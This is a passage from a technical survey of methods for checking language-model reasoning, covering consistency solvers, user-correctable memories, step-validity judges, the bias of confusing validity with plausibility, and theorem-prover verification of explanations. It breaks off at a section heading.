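Changing a label costs as much as the model's confidence in it, and breaking a rule costs as much as the weight of that rule. A program called a constraint solver then finds the set of labels with the lowest total cost:

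```
total cost = sum of confidences of the changed labels
           + sum of weights of the broken rules
```

One of the questions that Kassner and colleagues discuss asks what heating ice will do. The correct option is that it will leave a puddle, but the model labels this false. It also labels the negation false, while accepting that heating ice melts it, that melting results in a puddle, and that these two premises entail the correct option. Two rules are broken, and with illustrative confidences the solver could consider these repairs:

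| Repair | Cost | Remaining conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Relabel "Heating ice will leave a puddle" as true | 0.55 | none |
| Reject the step | 0.85 | the statement and its negation are both still false |
| Relabel "Melting will result in a puddle" as false | 0.90 | the statement and its negation are both still false |

The first repair is the cheapest and removes both conflicts, so REFLEX changes that label and gives the correct answer.

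Kassner and colleagues measured consistency by taking the rules whose premises the system labels true and counting how often it also labels the conclusion true.

| Questions | Consistency: model alone | Consistency: REFLEX | Accuracy: model alone | Accuracy: REFLEX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EntailmentBank | 87.0% | 96.1% | 79.4% | 79.9% |
| OBQA | 88.2% | 95.9% | 74.0% | 75.0% |
| QuaRTz | 85.7% | 96.6% | 80.2% | 80.0% |

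The gain in consistency is expected, since the solver searches for labels that break as few heavily weighted rules as possible, but accuracy barely changed. Beliefs can agree with one another and still be false, and the solver favors those in which the model has the most confidence. In one case, the model correctly labeled the claim that river deltas could always provide fresh water as false. But it also had high confidence in two false statements, that a river delta is a kind of water reservoir and that a water reservoir could always provide fresh water. REFLEX removed the inconsistency by relabeling the claim about river deltas as true.

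Kassner and colleagues examined 50 wrong answers and attributed about 30% to false beliefs that the system failed to correct. In another 30% or so, the network lacked a needed rule. For example, REFLEX concluded that a person can't survive the loss of a lung because the network had no rule that one lung is enough.

*Sound and Complete Neurosymbolic Reasoning with LLM-Grounded Interpretations* (2025) uses a simpler method to expose contradictions. It prompts a model once to verify an answer and once to refute it. Two positive replies reveal a contradiction, and two negative ones suggest that the model lacks the information to judge the answer. Asking only whether the answer is true would not reveal either problem.

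### Letting users correct the beliefs

A person who knows the subject can supply knowledge that a search for consistency cannot. In *Towards Teachable Reasoning Systems*, Dalvi Mishra, Tafjord and Clark (2022) added a memory of user corrections to Entailer to create TeachMe. When the system gives a wrong answer, the user reads the proof, marks a false sentence or adds a missing one, and has the system try again.

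As in the earlier penny example, TeachMe at first answers that a magnet can attract a penny. The user adds that a penny is made of copper, then rejects the claim that magnets attract copper, and TeachMe corrects its answer. TeachMe stores both corrections in its memory. When the user later asks about a copper pan, it retrieves the correction that magnets don't attract copper and answers correctly.

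For each new question, TeachMe retrieves up to five sentences from the memory that share words with the question and includes them in the model's input. It also makes the model write a separate proof starting with each retrieved sentence, plus one with no required first sentence. The system then compares the proofs' scores as usual. The model never changes, so a correction can influence an answer but can't guarantee it.

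Dalvi Mishra and colleagues first simulated the user with a program. Whenever TeachMe got a training question wrong, the program added the main fact from the reference explanation to the memory. Accuracy on new OBQA questions rose from 72.6% to 77.0%, and on QuaRTz from 73.6% to 75.9%. The program added facts for only about 30% of the training questions, yet accuracy was within about one point of what TeachMe reached with facts for all of them. However, many test questions relied on the same facts as the training questions. The researchers redivided QuaRTz to create this overlap, because a correction about magnets can't help if no later question involves magnets.

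Eight people from the researchers' own organization then taught the system using five questions it had answered wrongly, taking about 19 minutes on average. TeachMe's accuracy on 26 related questions rose from 38% to 55%. Across all eight users, 41 answers changed from wrong to right and seven from right to wrong. The researchers had chosen questions that were difficult for the system, so there was more room for improvement than usual.

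Some of TeachMe's improvement in the simulated OBQA test was luck. Dalvi Mishra and colleagues examined 50 of the 74 answers that changed from wrong to right. In 24% of those 50, TeachMe had retrieved an irrelevant fact and written an incoherent proof that happened to support the right answer. Irrelevant facts can also turn a right answer into a wrong one. After a user taught TeachMe that animals can navigate by magnetic patterns, it retrieved this fact for a question about which animal has gills and switched its answer from salmon to penguins.

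TeachMe's main weakness was retrieval. In 54% of 50 questions where the memory failed to help, the right fact was in the memory but TeachMe did not retrieve it. In another 24%, the fact was missing from the memory. A larger memory would make retrieval harder. It might also contain conflicting corrections from different users, which TeachMe has no way to resolve.

### Successors with newer models

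By 2025, general-purpose language models could write and judge premises without special training. *Bonsai* (Sanders and Van Durme, 2025) uses GPT-4o to break a claim into smaller claims until it can't split them any further. For each of these final claims, called leaves, Bonsai retrieves several pieces of evidence from a text, video or other source. A language model gives the leaf a starting probability based on general context, then adjusts that probability as it reads each piece of evidence.

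Bonsai can also multiply scores without assuming that the premises are independent. It scores one premise, then scores the other given that the first is true. If two premises each have a probability of 0.80 but are always both true or both false, plain multiplication gives 0.64, while Bonsai's method should give 0.80 × 1, or 0.80.

Sanders and Van Durme found that even this method penalizes answers with more leaves. Averaging the leaf scores avoids the penalty, but an answer can then score well despite one very improbable leaf. Having GPT-4o pick the answer after seeing all the leaves and their scores worked best, but it makes the choice less transparent because no fixed rule connects the scores to the answer.

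On 1,000 of the science questions behind EntailmentBank, Bonsai answered 87.7% correctly when it multiplied the leaf scores and 95.6% when GPT-4o picked the answer. Sanders and Van Durme list 74.1% for the larger Entailer and 71.4% for NELLIE. Much of the improvement probably comes from the stronger model, since GPT-4o alone scored 96.0% on a standard set of similar questions. Sanders and Van Durme also note that, unlike NELLIE and TreeWise, Bonsai doesn't try to show that the facts entail the answer. The evidence makes its leaves probable but need not entail them.

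Other recent systems apply parts of this approach to a chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes before its answer. When a step does not follow from the earlier statements, *VeriCoT* (2025) has a model propose the missing premises and keeps those that are consistent with them. *LogicTrack* (2026) works forward and requires the model to state the background assumptions behind every step. *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) uses GPT-5 to identify the earlier steps that each step relies on and arranges the steps in a tree so users can trace an error to its source, much as TeachMe's users did.

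## How well can a model judge whether one step follows?

Entailer uses the same model to write a step and to judge it, while NLProofS uses a separately trained verifier. Judging a step is hard for both, partly because everyday language has no exact rule for what follows from what, so a judge without further instructions has to apply its own standard.

Most steps also leave premises unstated. *BaRDa* (Clark, Dalvi Mishra and Tafjord, 2023) gives the example of concluding that a magnet can pick up paperclips because magnets can pick up steel objects and a paperclip is made of steel. The step also assumes that paperclips are light enough to lift, which is too obvious to write down. A judge has to fill in such trivial facts but still notice when a step lacks an important one.

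A step can also be invalid when its conclusion is true. In another of their examples, armor is made of metal and metal conducts heat, so armor conducts electricity. All three statements are true, but the conclusion doesn't follow because conducting heat is not the same as conducting electricity.

### A rubric from informal logic

Weir and colleagues tried to make the judgment more consistent by dividing it into parts. Their dataset, RDTE (Recognizing Decompositional Textual Entailment), contains about 1,000 steps written by GPT-4 and ChatGPT, each with a hypothesis and two or three premises. About a quarter concern school science and the rest HotpotQA questions. Some hypotheses are correct answers, some are premises from further down a tree, and some are the wrong answers GPT-4 rated closest to correct.

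Annotators scored four qualities from 1 to 5:

- **Relevance** is whether a premise makes a difference to the conclusion. "Birds have wings" is more relevant to whether birds can fly than "The earth has oxygen", even though birds need to breathe.
- **Acceptability** is whether a premise is true. Annotators scored it only for the science questions.
- **Redundancy** is whether a premise repeats what the others already contain. Informal logicians don't list it separately, but a search program wastes time if it has to prove the same thing twice.
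- **Sufficiency** is whether the premises together give enough reason to believe the hypothesis in the context of the question.

The annotators used a list of conditions that ties the sufficiency score to particular flaws. A step can still score 4 if it is missing only a fact that a ten-year-old would supply, but at most 3 if a ten-year-old would not supply it. A logical error or a premise that merely restates the hypothesis limits the score to 2. Steps that score 4 or 5 count as valid.

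One hypothesis is that a 2005 film called *Remedy* featured Frank Vincent, an actor from *The Sopranos* and several mob movies by the director Ralph De Vito. The premises are that Vincent appeared in *Remedy*, that he appeared in *The Sopranos* and several mob movies, and that De Vito directed several mob movies. Each premise is relevant and none is redundant, but they don't show that Vincent's mob movies were the ones De Vito directed, and the step scored 3.

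Only 27% of the steps passed. Almost half had at least one irrelevant premise, and 36% had a redundant one. Two annotators scored each step independently, then discussed and settled any disagreement about whether it passed. Before discussion, their chance-corrected agreement was 0.53, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.34 and 0.31 for the two earlier collections. The rubric helped considerably, but annotators still had to use their own judgment.

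### How models scored against the rubric

Weir and colleagues then compared models' verdicts with the final labels. Precision is the share of accepted steps that are valid, and recall is the share of valid steps that the model accepts. They combined the two in a score called F0.5, which gives more weight to precision, because a wrongly accepted step sends a search down a useless path and may end up in the proof:

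```
F0.5 = 1.25 × precision × recall / (0.25 × precision + recall)
```

| Judge | Science: precision | Science: recall | Science: F0.5 | HotpotQA: F0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, with the rubric and examples | 55 | 90 | 59 | 53 |
| GPT-4, with simple yes-or-no questions | 40 | 72 | 44 | 48 |
| ChatGPT, with the rubric and examples | 31 | 97 | 36 | 35 |
| Entailer, 11 billion parameters | 45 | 68 | 48 | 38 |
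| RoBERTa, trained on GPT-4's judgments | 68 | 57 | 66 | 56 |

A judge that accepted every step would have a precision of 27% and a recall of 100% on the whole dataset, for an F0.5 of about 32. ChatGPT scored only slightly higher. On the science steps, GPT-4 scored 15 points higher with the rubric than with the simple questions, so part of the difficulty was knowing which standard to apply. *Dissecting Logical Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) still uses a simple question of this kind, asking a model only for a true or false answer on whether the premises entail the conclusion.

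The small RoBERTa classifier beat GPT-4, although it was trained on about 20,000 of GPT-4's judgments in each subject. RoBERTa is more precise but misses 43% of the valid science steps, while GPT-4 with examples misses only 10%. If precision and recall counted equally, GPT-4 would score higher, at 68 to RoBERTa's 62.

Weir and colleagues conclude that the models fall short of human performance, but they did not score a person against the final labels. The closest comparisons are the 79% agreement between annotators and the correlation between GPT-4's scores and the annotators' scores, which was 0.61 for science and 0.44 for HotpotQA. A correlation of 1 would mean that GPT-4 ranked the steps in the same order as the annotators.

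### A better judge in TreeWise

The purpose of the classifiers was to improve TreeWise, a search program that succeeded NELLIE. TreeWise works backward from a hypothesis but can use ordinary Wikipedia passages as well as a clean list of facts. For each hypothesis, it does the following:

1. It retrieves passages and checks whether any of them entails the hypothesis by itself.
2. It checks whether the hypothesis paraphrases one it has already considered, to avoid repeating the work.
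3. A language model draws inferences from the passages, then proposes about 40 sets of premises, or 80 for the hypothesis at the top of the tree.
4. The program merges duplicates, and the classifiers discard the sets that don't entail the hypothesis.
5. It repeats the process for each remaining premise until it finds a complete proof or reaches its limit.

A single question can require hundreds of verdicts, so GPT-4 was too slow and expensive to use as the judge. Weir and colleagues instead used RoBERTa and a version of ChatGPT, both trained on GPT-4's judgments. They compared these judges with ordinary ChatGPT and NELLIE's older classifier in the same program.

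| Questions and source of facts | Accuracy: older judges | Accuracy: new judges | Tree quality: older judges | Tree quality: new judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EntailmentBank, WorldTree | 72.8% | 79.2% | 71.6 | 75.2 |
| EntailmentBank, Wikipedia | 69.0% | 73.2% | 71.9 | 74.7 |
| HotpotQA, Wikipedia | 46.1% | 51.3% | 62.9 | 66.6 |

GPT-4 scored every step under the rubric, and a tree's quality was the lowest score among its steps. This measure favors the new judges, because they had learned to imitate GPT-4. The accuracy results don't have that problem, since the correct answers are independent of GPT-4. Accuracy rose in all three settings, with about 22 more correct answers out of 340 in the best case.

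The new judges also helped two simpler methods, though less reliably. These methods generate five trees for each answer and keep the best. With the new judges, accuracy rose in four of six comparisons, stayed the same in one and fell in one. A better judge therefore seems useful even without an extensive search.

### Separating facts from reasoning

A model could score low on RDTE because it reasons poorly or because it doesn't know the facts, since a false premise also lowers a science step's score. BaRDa distinguishes these causes by having the model judge whether each sentence is true separately from whether the step is valid. Of its 3,000 steps, 1,787 are valid, and some of these have false premises. For example, "Armor is made of wood" and "Wood conducts electricity" together entail that armor conducts electricity.

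Clark and colleagues tested how well four OpenAI models judge whether a sentence is true and whether a step follows. GPT-4 was the best at both, judging 87.1% of the sentences and 79.2% of the steps correctly. But its accuracy on the steps depended heavily on whether the sentences in them were true.

| | All sentences true | At least one sentence false |
|---|---|---|
| Valid steps judged correctly | 92.1% | 75.2% |
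| Invalid steps judged correctly | 42.1% | 90.0% |

GPT-4 accepted 58% of the invalid steps when all the sentences were true, compared with 10% when at least one was false. In many cases it may have rejected an invalid step because a sentence was false, not because the reasoning was bad. The smallest model, a version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion parameters, accepted nearly every step. For example, it accepted that galaxies have stars because galaxies and stars are both celestial bodies.

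The labels in BaRDa also depend on a particular standard, so a verdict of "valid" is hard to interpret without knowing what instructions the judge was given. Clark and colleagues chose the steps on which crowd workers agreed most, but Weir and colleagues found that GPT-4 accepted only 46% of BaRDa's valid steps when it applied the RDTE rubric with examples. It accepted 85% when it was given BaRDa's own simpler questions.

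### Confusing validity with plausibility

The pattern in BaRDa resembles a bias psychologists have long observed in people, the tendency to accept bad arguments for believable conclusions. In *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025) studied this bias in language models using 1,280 syllogisms, which are arguments with two premises about categories. Strict logical rules determine whether a syllogism is valid, so disagreement about everyday standards can't explain the models' errors. One valid syllogism is "All canines are cats. All canines are dogs. So some dogs are cats." An invalid one is "No dogs are cats. No canines are cats. So some dogs are canines."

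The table shows accuracy for two models that answered either directly or after writing out their reasoning.

| Syllogism | Qwen2.5-32B, direct | Qwen2.5-32B, with reasoning | Qwen3-14B, direct | Qwen3-14B, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, true conclusion | 100% | 98.7% | 97.3% | 95.3% |
| Valid, false conclusion | 60.9% | 93.1% | 60.9% | 92.5% |
| Invalid, true conclusion | 67.5% | 86.6% | 90.8% | 99.1% |
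| Invalid, false conclusion | 98.0% | 100% | 97.1% | 99.9% |

Bertolazzi and colleagues measure the bias as the average gain in accuracy when valid syllogisms have true conclusions and invalid ones have false conclusions. When Qwen2.5-32B answers directly, the gain is 39 points for valid syllogisms and 31 for invalid ones, an average of 35. Writing out the reasoning reduced the bias to about 10 points, and to almost nothing for Qwen3-14B.

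They then looked for the source of the bias inside the models. A model represents its input as vectors, and they calculated a "validity direction" from the vectors just before it gives its verdict:

```
validity direction = average vector before "valid"
                     − average vector before "invalid"
```

They calculated a plausibility direction in the same way from questions about whether single sentences are true. Its similarity to the validity direction was about 0.5 to 0.6, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. Directions for unrelated judgments, such as whether a request is harmful, had similarities of −0.17 to 0.13 with the validity direction. Adding or subtracting the plausibility direction in some of the model's later layers also reversed many of its verdicts on validity, which is evidence that the overlap affects those verdicts.

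Across ten models, the bias was stronger when the directions were more similar. But having the models write out their reasoning reduced the bias without making the directions less similar, so the similarity can't fully explain the bias. Bertolazzi and colleagues suspect that the confusion comes from training texts, in which valid arguments usually have true premises, but they did not test this.

In Qwen2.5-32B, shifting the vectors toward those typical of judging validity and away from those typical of judging truth reduced the bias from 35 points to 7, but accuracy rose only from 81.6% to 82.2%. The model still made almost as many mistakes, though they depended much less on whether the conclusion was true.

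SemEval, an annual series of language-processing competitions, made this bias the subject of a 2026 contest on syllogisms in twelve languages. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a seven-billion-parameter model on examples in which abstract placeholders replaced real things. It judged 96.3% of the English syllogisms correctly, with a remaining bias of about two points on the contest's measure. Fu, He and colleagues (2026) used a program and a language model to identify each syllogism's form, then looked up that form in a table of the 24 valid ones. Their system got a perfect score on the basic English task.

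These methods are harder to apply to entailment trees because most everyday steps don't have a standard form, and a judge needs world knowledge to supply the premises they leave out. Replacing "paperclip" with a meaningless word would remove the bias, but the judge could then no longer use the fact that paperclips are light. The judge has to fill small gaps with world knowledge without accepting a step that has a large gap just because its conclusion seems true.

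### Newer models as judges

Zheng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Correctness*, tested how well GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 could judge steps that ten models wrote for three sets of logic problems. The judges labeled each statement true, false or unknown given the premises. Their F1 scores, averaged over the labels, ranged from 38% to 61% on the three sets, while a method that uses a theorem prover scored 84% to 94%. The judges often rejected correct steps that left some of the reasoning unstated, and they confused "false" with "unknown".

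Those averages probably make the judges look worse than they are. Each label counts equally, however rare it is, so if every step is true and a judge calls one false, its score falls to about 50%. A single mistake like this could explain why GPT-4o scored 49.8% on DeepSeek-R1's steps for one set of problems. In a separate test, Zheng and colleagues altered the reasoning for 200 problems so that it contained a false step, lacked a necessary one, both or neither. GPT-4o identified the type correctly in 81% of cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 90%. Both had trouble deciding whether the steps were enough to prove the conclusion.

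Models can also misjudge steps when a solution takes an unusual route. *Beyond the Answer Key* (2026) tests models on step-by-step solutions to linear equations, where the correct verdicts are known exactly. Models that did well on standard solutions often failed on valid but unconventional ones, especially when they had to find the first invalid step. Extra training helped some models more than others. Taking a majority vote over several verdicts sometimes made the results worse, because if a model makes the same mistake most of the time, the majority verdict will be wrong even when some of its verdicts are correct.

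Training a model specifically to judge steps can help considerably. In *SAFE* (Kwon, Yoon and Hwang, 2026), models answered multi-hop questions one step at a time, using ten passages. When five models with 4 to 14 billion parameters checked their own steps, their average accuracy fell from 76.7% to 75.2%, and only one model improved. With a separately trained verifier, the average was 85.6%.

The verifier was a trained version of Qwen3-8B, which was also one of the five models. Qwen3-8B answered 80.6% of the questions correctly without checking, 77.5% when it checked itself and 86.3% with the trained verifier. The improvement therefore did not require a larger or fundamentally different model. GPT-5.4 mini showed the same pattern, at 86.7%, 84.3% and 90.0%, though that test had only 300 questions.

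These figures measure how often the models answered correctly, not how often the verifier judged a step correctly. The verifier had trained on questions from the same three collections. It also suggests how to correct the steps it rejects. When Kwon and colleagues limited the verifier to explaining what was wrong, Gemma 3 12B's accuracy rose from 77.8% to 81.9%, compared with 86.2% when the model also received suggestions. About half of that model's gain therefore depended on the suggestions.

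Researchers seem to have published few tests of the newest models on everyday steps like those in RDTE. *Confidence Reasoning Graphs* (2026) uses GPT-5.6 Sol and two other models to judge how well models break claims into smaller ones. The judges rated the smaller claims as entailing the original more consistently than the original entailed each of them. These results are the models' own verdicts, so they don't show how often the judges are right.

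### How errors add up along a proof

Even a small error rate matters in a long proof. At 90% per step, a three-step proof is wholly valid about 73% of the time, provided that errors in different steps are independent. Under the same assumption, the probability for ten steps is:

```
0.9^10 = 0.35
```

Errors are independent if an error in one step doesn't change the chance of an error in another. This is doubtful, since a difficult question can cause several errors in the same proof, and one garbled conclusion often leads to another. When errors cluster like this, the same number of errors invalidates fewer proofs. At one extreme, a tenth of the proofs contain all the errors and the rest are valid. At the other, no two errors fall in the same proof, so they invalidate as many proofs as possible.

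For three steps, the probability that the whole proof is valid must therefore lie between 0.7 and 0.9, so assuming that the steps are independent makes little difference. For ten steps, it could be anywhere from 0 to 0.9, so the figure of 0.35 depends almost entirely on that assumption.

*ReProbe* (2025) reports how often the steps in models' solutions to mathematics problems are correct, with DeepSeek-R1 as the judge. Qwen3-8B got 85.5% of its steps right on MATH, a set of competition problems, and Phi-4, another small model, got 95.7% right on easier school problems. Solutions averaged about six steps in both cases. If errors were independent across steps, about 39% of six-step solutions would be free of errors at Qwen3-8B's rate and 77% at Phi-4's, so a difference of ten points per step would nearly double the share of error-free solutions.

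The calculation also treats each step as either valid or invalid, although a step can follow correctly from a doubtful earlier conclusion. *Probabilistic Soundness Guarantees in LLM Reasoning Chains* (2025) instead estimates how reliably each claim follows from earlier claims, allowing for uncertainty about those claims.

### Why more search needs a better verifier

A search program tries many candidate steps and keeps those that the verifier accepts. Suppose the hypothesis is false and all the available facts are true, so that no valid proof exists. If the verifier wrongly accepts 5% of invalid steps, and its mistakes on different candidates are independent, the probability that it accepts at least one of 20 is:

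```
1 − 0.95^20 = 0.64
```

A verifier that is right about 95% of invalid steps will thus accept a bad argument for this hypothesis more often than not. The probability rises with the number of candidates:

| Invalid candidates tried | Verifier wrongly accepts 5% | Verifier wrongly accepts 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 1% |
| 20 | 64% | 18% |
| 100 | 99% | 63% |

A program that tries five times as many candidates needs a verifier with about one-fifth the error rate to keep the same risk. Lowering the risk to 5% with 20 candidates would require a verifier that accepts only about one in 400 invalid steps.

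Real verifiers fall far short of this standard. The precision and recall of the trained RoBERTa classifier imply that it accepts about 10% of the invalid science steps in RDTE, assuming that 27% of the science steps are valid, as in the whole dataset. TreeWise generates about 40 candidate steps for each hypothesis. At these rates, about 29 would be invalid, and the classifier would accept about three of them. TreeWise would reject some of those three later, because it also uses other classifiers and must find support for each step's premises.

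If the hypothesis is true, searching further may find a valid proof that a shorter search would miss. But this benefit shrinks once the program has found a good proof, while each additional candidate is another chance for a mistake. In a multiple-choice question, the program also searches for proofs of the wrong answers, and one bad step with a high score can make a wrong answer win. This may partly explain why the smaller version of Entailer that Weir, Clark and Van Durme tested was much less accurate when it searched to a depth of three than when it used one-step proofs.

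The 64% figure also assumes that the verifier's mistakes on the 20 candidates are independent. If the candidates are near-copies of one another, the verifier will tend to accept or reject them all, and the risk could be as low as 5%. If its mistakes rarely coincide, the risk could be higher than 64%. The error rate also varies with the kind of step. In BaRDa, GPT-4 accepted only 10% of the invalid steps that contained a false sentence, a group that includes any invalid step ending in a false hypothesis. It accepted 58% of the invalid steps in which every sentence was true, which can occur when the hypothesis is true. At that rate, the chance of accepting at least one of three invalid candidates would be 93% if the mistakes were independent, so a program could easily support a right answer with a bad proof.

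A second verifier helps only to the extent that its mistakes differ from the first's. If two verifiers each wrongly accept 5% of invalid steps, independently, only 0.25% will pass both, and the chance of accepting at least one of 20 invalid candidates falls from 64% to 5%. The second verifier adds much less protection if both accept plausible conclusions that don't follow, because they will then accept many of the same invalid steps.

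## What does checking the steps with a theorem prover add?

A theorem prover accepts a conclusion only if it can derive that conclusion from the premises by fixed rules of logic. A trained verifier can accept an invalid step by mistake, and the risk grows with the number of candidate steps it checks. A prover doesn't have this weakness, but it works only on formulas, so a language model first has to translate the sentences, and the translation may be wrong.

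### From sentences to a formal test

Quan, Valentino and colleagues (2024), in *Verification and Refinement of Natural Language Explanations through LLM-Symbolic Theorem Proving*, describe Explanation-Refiner, which combines a language model with a prover called Isabelle. It starts from a hypothesis and an explanation that a person wrote for it:

1. The model translates each sentence of the explanation into an axiom, a formula that the prover takes as given. It translates the hypothesis into a theorem to prove.
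2. The prover reports formulas that it can't read, such as those with a missing bracket, and the model corrects them.
3. The model plans a proof in English and then writes it as formal steps.
4. The prover tests the steps. If they all pass, the system accepts the explanation.
5. If a step fails, the model receives that step, the error message and the sentences behind it, and revises the explanation. The cycle then repeats, up to ten times.

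Quan, Valentino and colleagues (2025), in *Faithful and Robust LLM-Driven Theorem Proving for NLI Explanations*, print an explanation with two premises that fails this test. Slightly simplified, the translation is:

```
Premise 1:   Some viruses have an envelope of phospholipids and proteins.
             There are x, y, z and w such that
             Virus(x), Envelope(y), Phospholipids(z), Proteins(w),
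             Has(x, y), Of(y, z), Of(y, w)

Premise 2:   Proteins are sometimes coats of a virus.
             There are x and y such that
             Protein(x), Virus(y), Coat(x), Of(x, y)

Hypothesis:  Some viruses have a coating of phospholipids.
             There are x, y and z such that
             Virus(x), Coating(y), Phospholipids(z), Has(x, y), Of(y, z)
```

The proof fails because the prover treats "Envelope" and "Coating" as unrelated labels. Premise 1 describes a virus with an envelope made of phospholipids, but the hypothesis requires a coating made of them. Premise 2 doesn't help, since it uses a third label, "Coat", and applies it to proteins.

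The model then added two sentences, that an envelope can be considered a type of coating and that phospholipids are a component of some viruses' envelopes. The prover accepted the revised explanation. The second addition only repeats part of premise 1, but the first supplies the missing link, which one could translate like this:

```
For every y: if Envelope(y), then Coating(y)
```

Many readers would have accepted the original step because they would have filled the gap without noticing it. The formal test makes the assumption explicit, so people can question it. This rule, for example, covers every envelope, including paper ones, which are not coatings.

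### What a passed test guarantees

When the prover finds a proof, the formal conclusion follows from the formal premises. The proof does not guarantee that the formulas mean what the sentences mean, or that the premises are true. For example, the prover would accept the argument that a rabbit has six legs because it is an animal and animals have six legs.

The guarantee is also useless if the formal premises contradict one another, because any conclusion then follows from them, even a false one. A conclusion follows from premises when no situation makes the premises all true and the conclusion false, and no situation makes contradictory premises all true.

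A failed test shows even less, because the cause may be an invalid step, an obvious premise that was left out, a bad translation or a proof that the prover could not find in the time allowed.

### How often repair succeeds

The 2025 paper introduces a successor, Faithful-Refiner. It first has the model analyze each sentence's grammar, so that the formula records who did what to whom. It also checks for contradictions by having the prover try to prove "False" from the premises. If the first proof attempt fails, a program derives further consequences of the explanation to help the model plan a new proof.

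Both systems worked on 100 human-written explanations from each of three collections. The e-SNLI explanations have one sentence and are about everyday scenes, the QASC explanations usually have two sentences, and the WorldTree explanations have up to 16. The table shows the share of explanations that passed before and after repair.

| System and model | e-SNLI | QASC | WorldTree |
|---|---|---|---|
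| Explanation-Refiner, GPT-4 (2024) | 36%, then 84% | 12%, then 55% | 2%, then 37% |
| Explanation-Refiner, GPT-4o (2025) | 31%, then 71% | 4%, then 26% | 2%, then 13% |
| Faithful-Refiner, GPT-4o | 39%, then 89% | 10%, then 79% | 9%, then 56% |
| Faithful-Refiner, DeepSeek-V3 | 41%, then 95% | 17%, then 90% | 7%, then 73% |

Fewer than one in ten WorldTree explanations passed the theorem prover's check at first. Explanations can fail because people leave out facts that seem obvious, but badly formed formulas also caused many of the failures, so the pass rate doesn't measure how good the explanations were.

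Explanation-Refiner did much worse in the 2025 test than in the original 2024 one, despite using a newer model. With GPT-4o on WorldTree, Faithful-Refiner scored 43 points higher than Explanation-Refiner in the 2025 test, but only 19 points higher than Explanation-Refiner's 2024 result.

Repair depends heavily on feedback about which step failed. When Quan and colleagues gave GPT-4o only a pass or fail result for the whole proof, Faithful-Refiner's success rate on WorldTree fell from 56% to 17%. When they instead removed the step that corrects badly formed formulas, it fell from 56% to 24%. Repair also takes many calls to the model, averaging about 25 per WorldTree explanation even with DeepSeek-V3, the most successful model.

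The explanation that finally passes differs from the one a person wrote, so it may contain new falsehoods. For the 2024 system, Quan and colleagues had people read the repaired explanations from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The readers found no false sentences in e-SNLI or WorldTree, and the reported percentages for QASC work out to one flawed explanation per model. One false claim was that all tetrapods have four limbs, which is not true of snakes. Some explanations, mostly in WorldTree, passed only by restating the hypothesis.

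These results are encouraging, but in QASC and WorldTree the hypothesis always came from the correct answer. A system that adds sentences until a proof passes might also produce a passing proof for a wrong answer, and the success rates don't measure how often this would happen.

### Errors that the prover can't detect

A prover can't detect a mistranslation if the resulting formula is well formed. For the 2025 paper, people inspected 100 randomly chosen translated problems for each of four models. In WorldTree, 16% to 31% of the translations had a quantifier error, such as "all" where the sentence means "some", and 8% to 23% had a faulty if-then statement. In the simpler e-SNLI, each kind of error affected at most 10%. The paper lists these rates under Explanation-Refiner but also uses them as the baseline for variants of Faithful-Refiner, so it is unclear which system they describe. The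 sample also includes failed attempts, so the error rate among accepted explanations could differ.

Faithful-Refiner has the model check the quantifiers in its formulas against world knowledge, to catch axioms such as "all animals are mammals". When Quan and colleagues removed this check, quantifier errors became more common for every model and collection, by 3 to 15 percentage points. The success rate never fell by more than seven points, and it rose in five of twelve comparisons. Because the prover accepted about as many explanations when more of the translations were wrong, a high success rate is poor evidence of accurate translation.

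An automatic measure of the formulas' accuracy turns each one back into simple English and compares it with the original sentence. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, Faithful-Refiner averaged 0.79 on e-SNLI and 0.60 on WorldTree, compared with 0.67 and 0.42 for Explanation-Refiner. The measure is lenient. For "The boy is inside of the building", a formula that loses the connection between the boy and the building still scores 0.81, compared with 0.93 for a correct one.

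### Checking one step at a time

Translating a whole problem is risky because a single bad formula can ruin the proof. Canoğlu and Qara (2026), in *Prove What You Can*, instead translate and test each step of a model's proof separately. (They mention that a 2026 successor to the systems above, Decompose-and-Formalise, also works step by step, checking an entailment tree from the bottom up and rewriting the steps that fail.)

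Their system has three stages:

1. The model writes a proof tree in ordinary sentences and labels the hypothesis true, false or uncertain. Each step cites the premises and earlier conclusions that support it.
2. A program translates each step on its own, and a prover tests whether the cited support entails the conclusion. The system keeps the steps that pass and discards the rest.
3. If the model answered "uncertain", the prover tries to prove the hypothesis and then its negation, from the original premises and the accepted steps. If either proof succeeds, the answer changes to "true" or "false".

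The system never revises an answer of "true" or "false", even if steps in the proof fail. In one case, the model concluded that Beijing is not in southern China because it is in northern China. The prover rejected the step, since no premise rules out a city being in both, but the system kept the answer "false" when the official answer was "uncertain". Canoğlu and Qara also tried letting the prover overturn such answers. It overturned only 13 of 2,500, making seven correct answers wrong and correcting three wrong ones.

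The experiments tested five models, including GPT-5 Nano and Grok 4.3, on four sets of logic problems. One set was too easy to show a difference. The table gives average accuracy on the other three. It also includes two variants of the third stage that use different sentences as premises.

| Method | FOLIO | ProofWriter | ProverQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own answer | 82.3% | 87.4% | 65.0% |
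| Prover uses the original premises only | 86.9% | 97.4% | 77.0% |
| Prover also uses every step | 85.2% | 93.1% | 77.0% |
| Prover also uses the accepted steps (full system) | 88.4% | 96.8% | 78.8% |

The full system scores considerably higher than the model alone, but most of the gain comes from giving the prover a second attempt at the problem. The accepted steps add less than two points on FOLIO and ProverQA and slightly lower the score on ProofWriter. Checking the steps still matters if the prover will use them, because adding them all unchecked lowered scores by two to four points.

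The models' main weakness was stopping too soon rather than writing invalid steps. The prover accepted 93% of their steps, but on ProverQA, where proofs need six to nine steps, the models answered "uncertain" for 47% of the hypotheses that had a definite answer. In a ProofWriter example, Grok 4.3 had to decide whether Bob is green. From the fact that Bob is cold, it derived that he is smart, then stopped four steps short of proving that he is not green. The prover found the proof without using that first step, so the final answer did not depend on the model's tree.

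Many of the rejected steps rely on unstated knowledge, like the virus example. In another case, one premise is that all restaurants popular with local residents have ratings above 9. A model applied this to Subway, and the prover rejected the step because the premises don't include the fact that Subway is a restaurant. Later steps that depended on this conclusion still passed, because the prover tests each step on the assumption that the statements it cites are true. On FOLIO, about 13% of the accepted steps cite at least one rejected step, so a tree is fully checked only if every step passes.

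### Right and wrong answers from contradictory formulas

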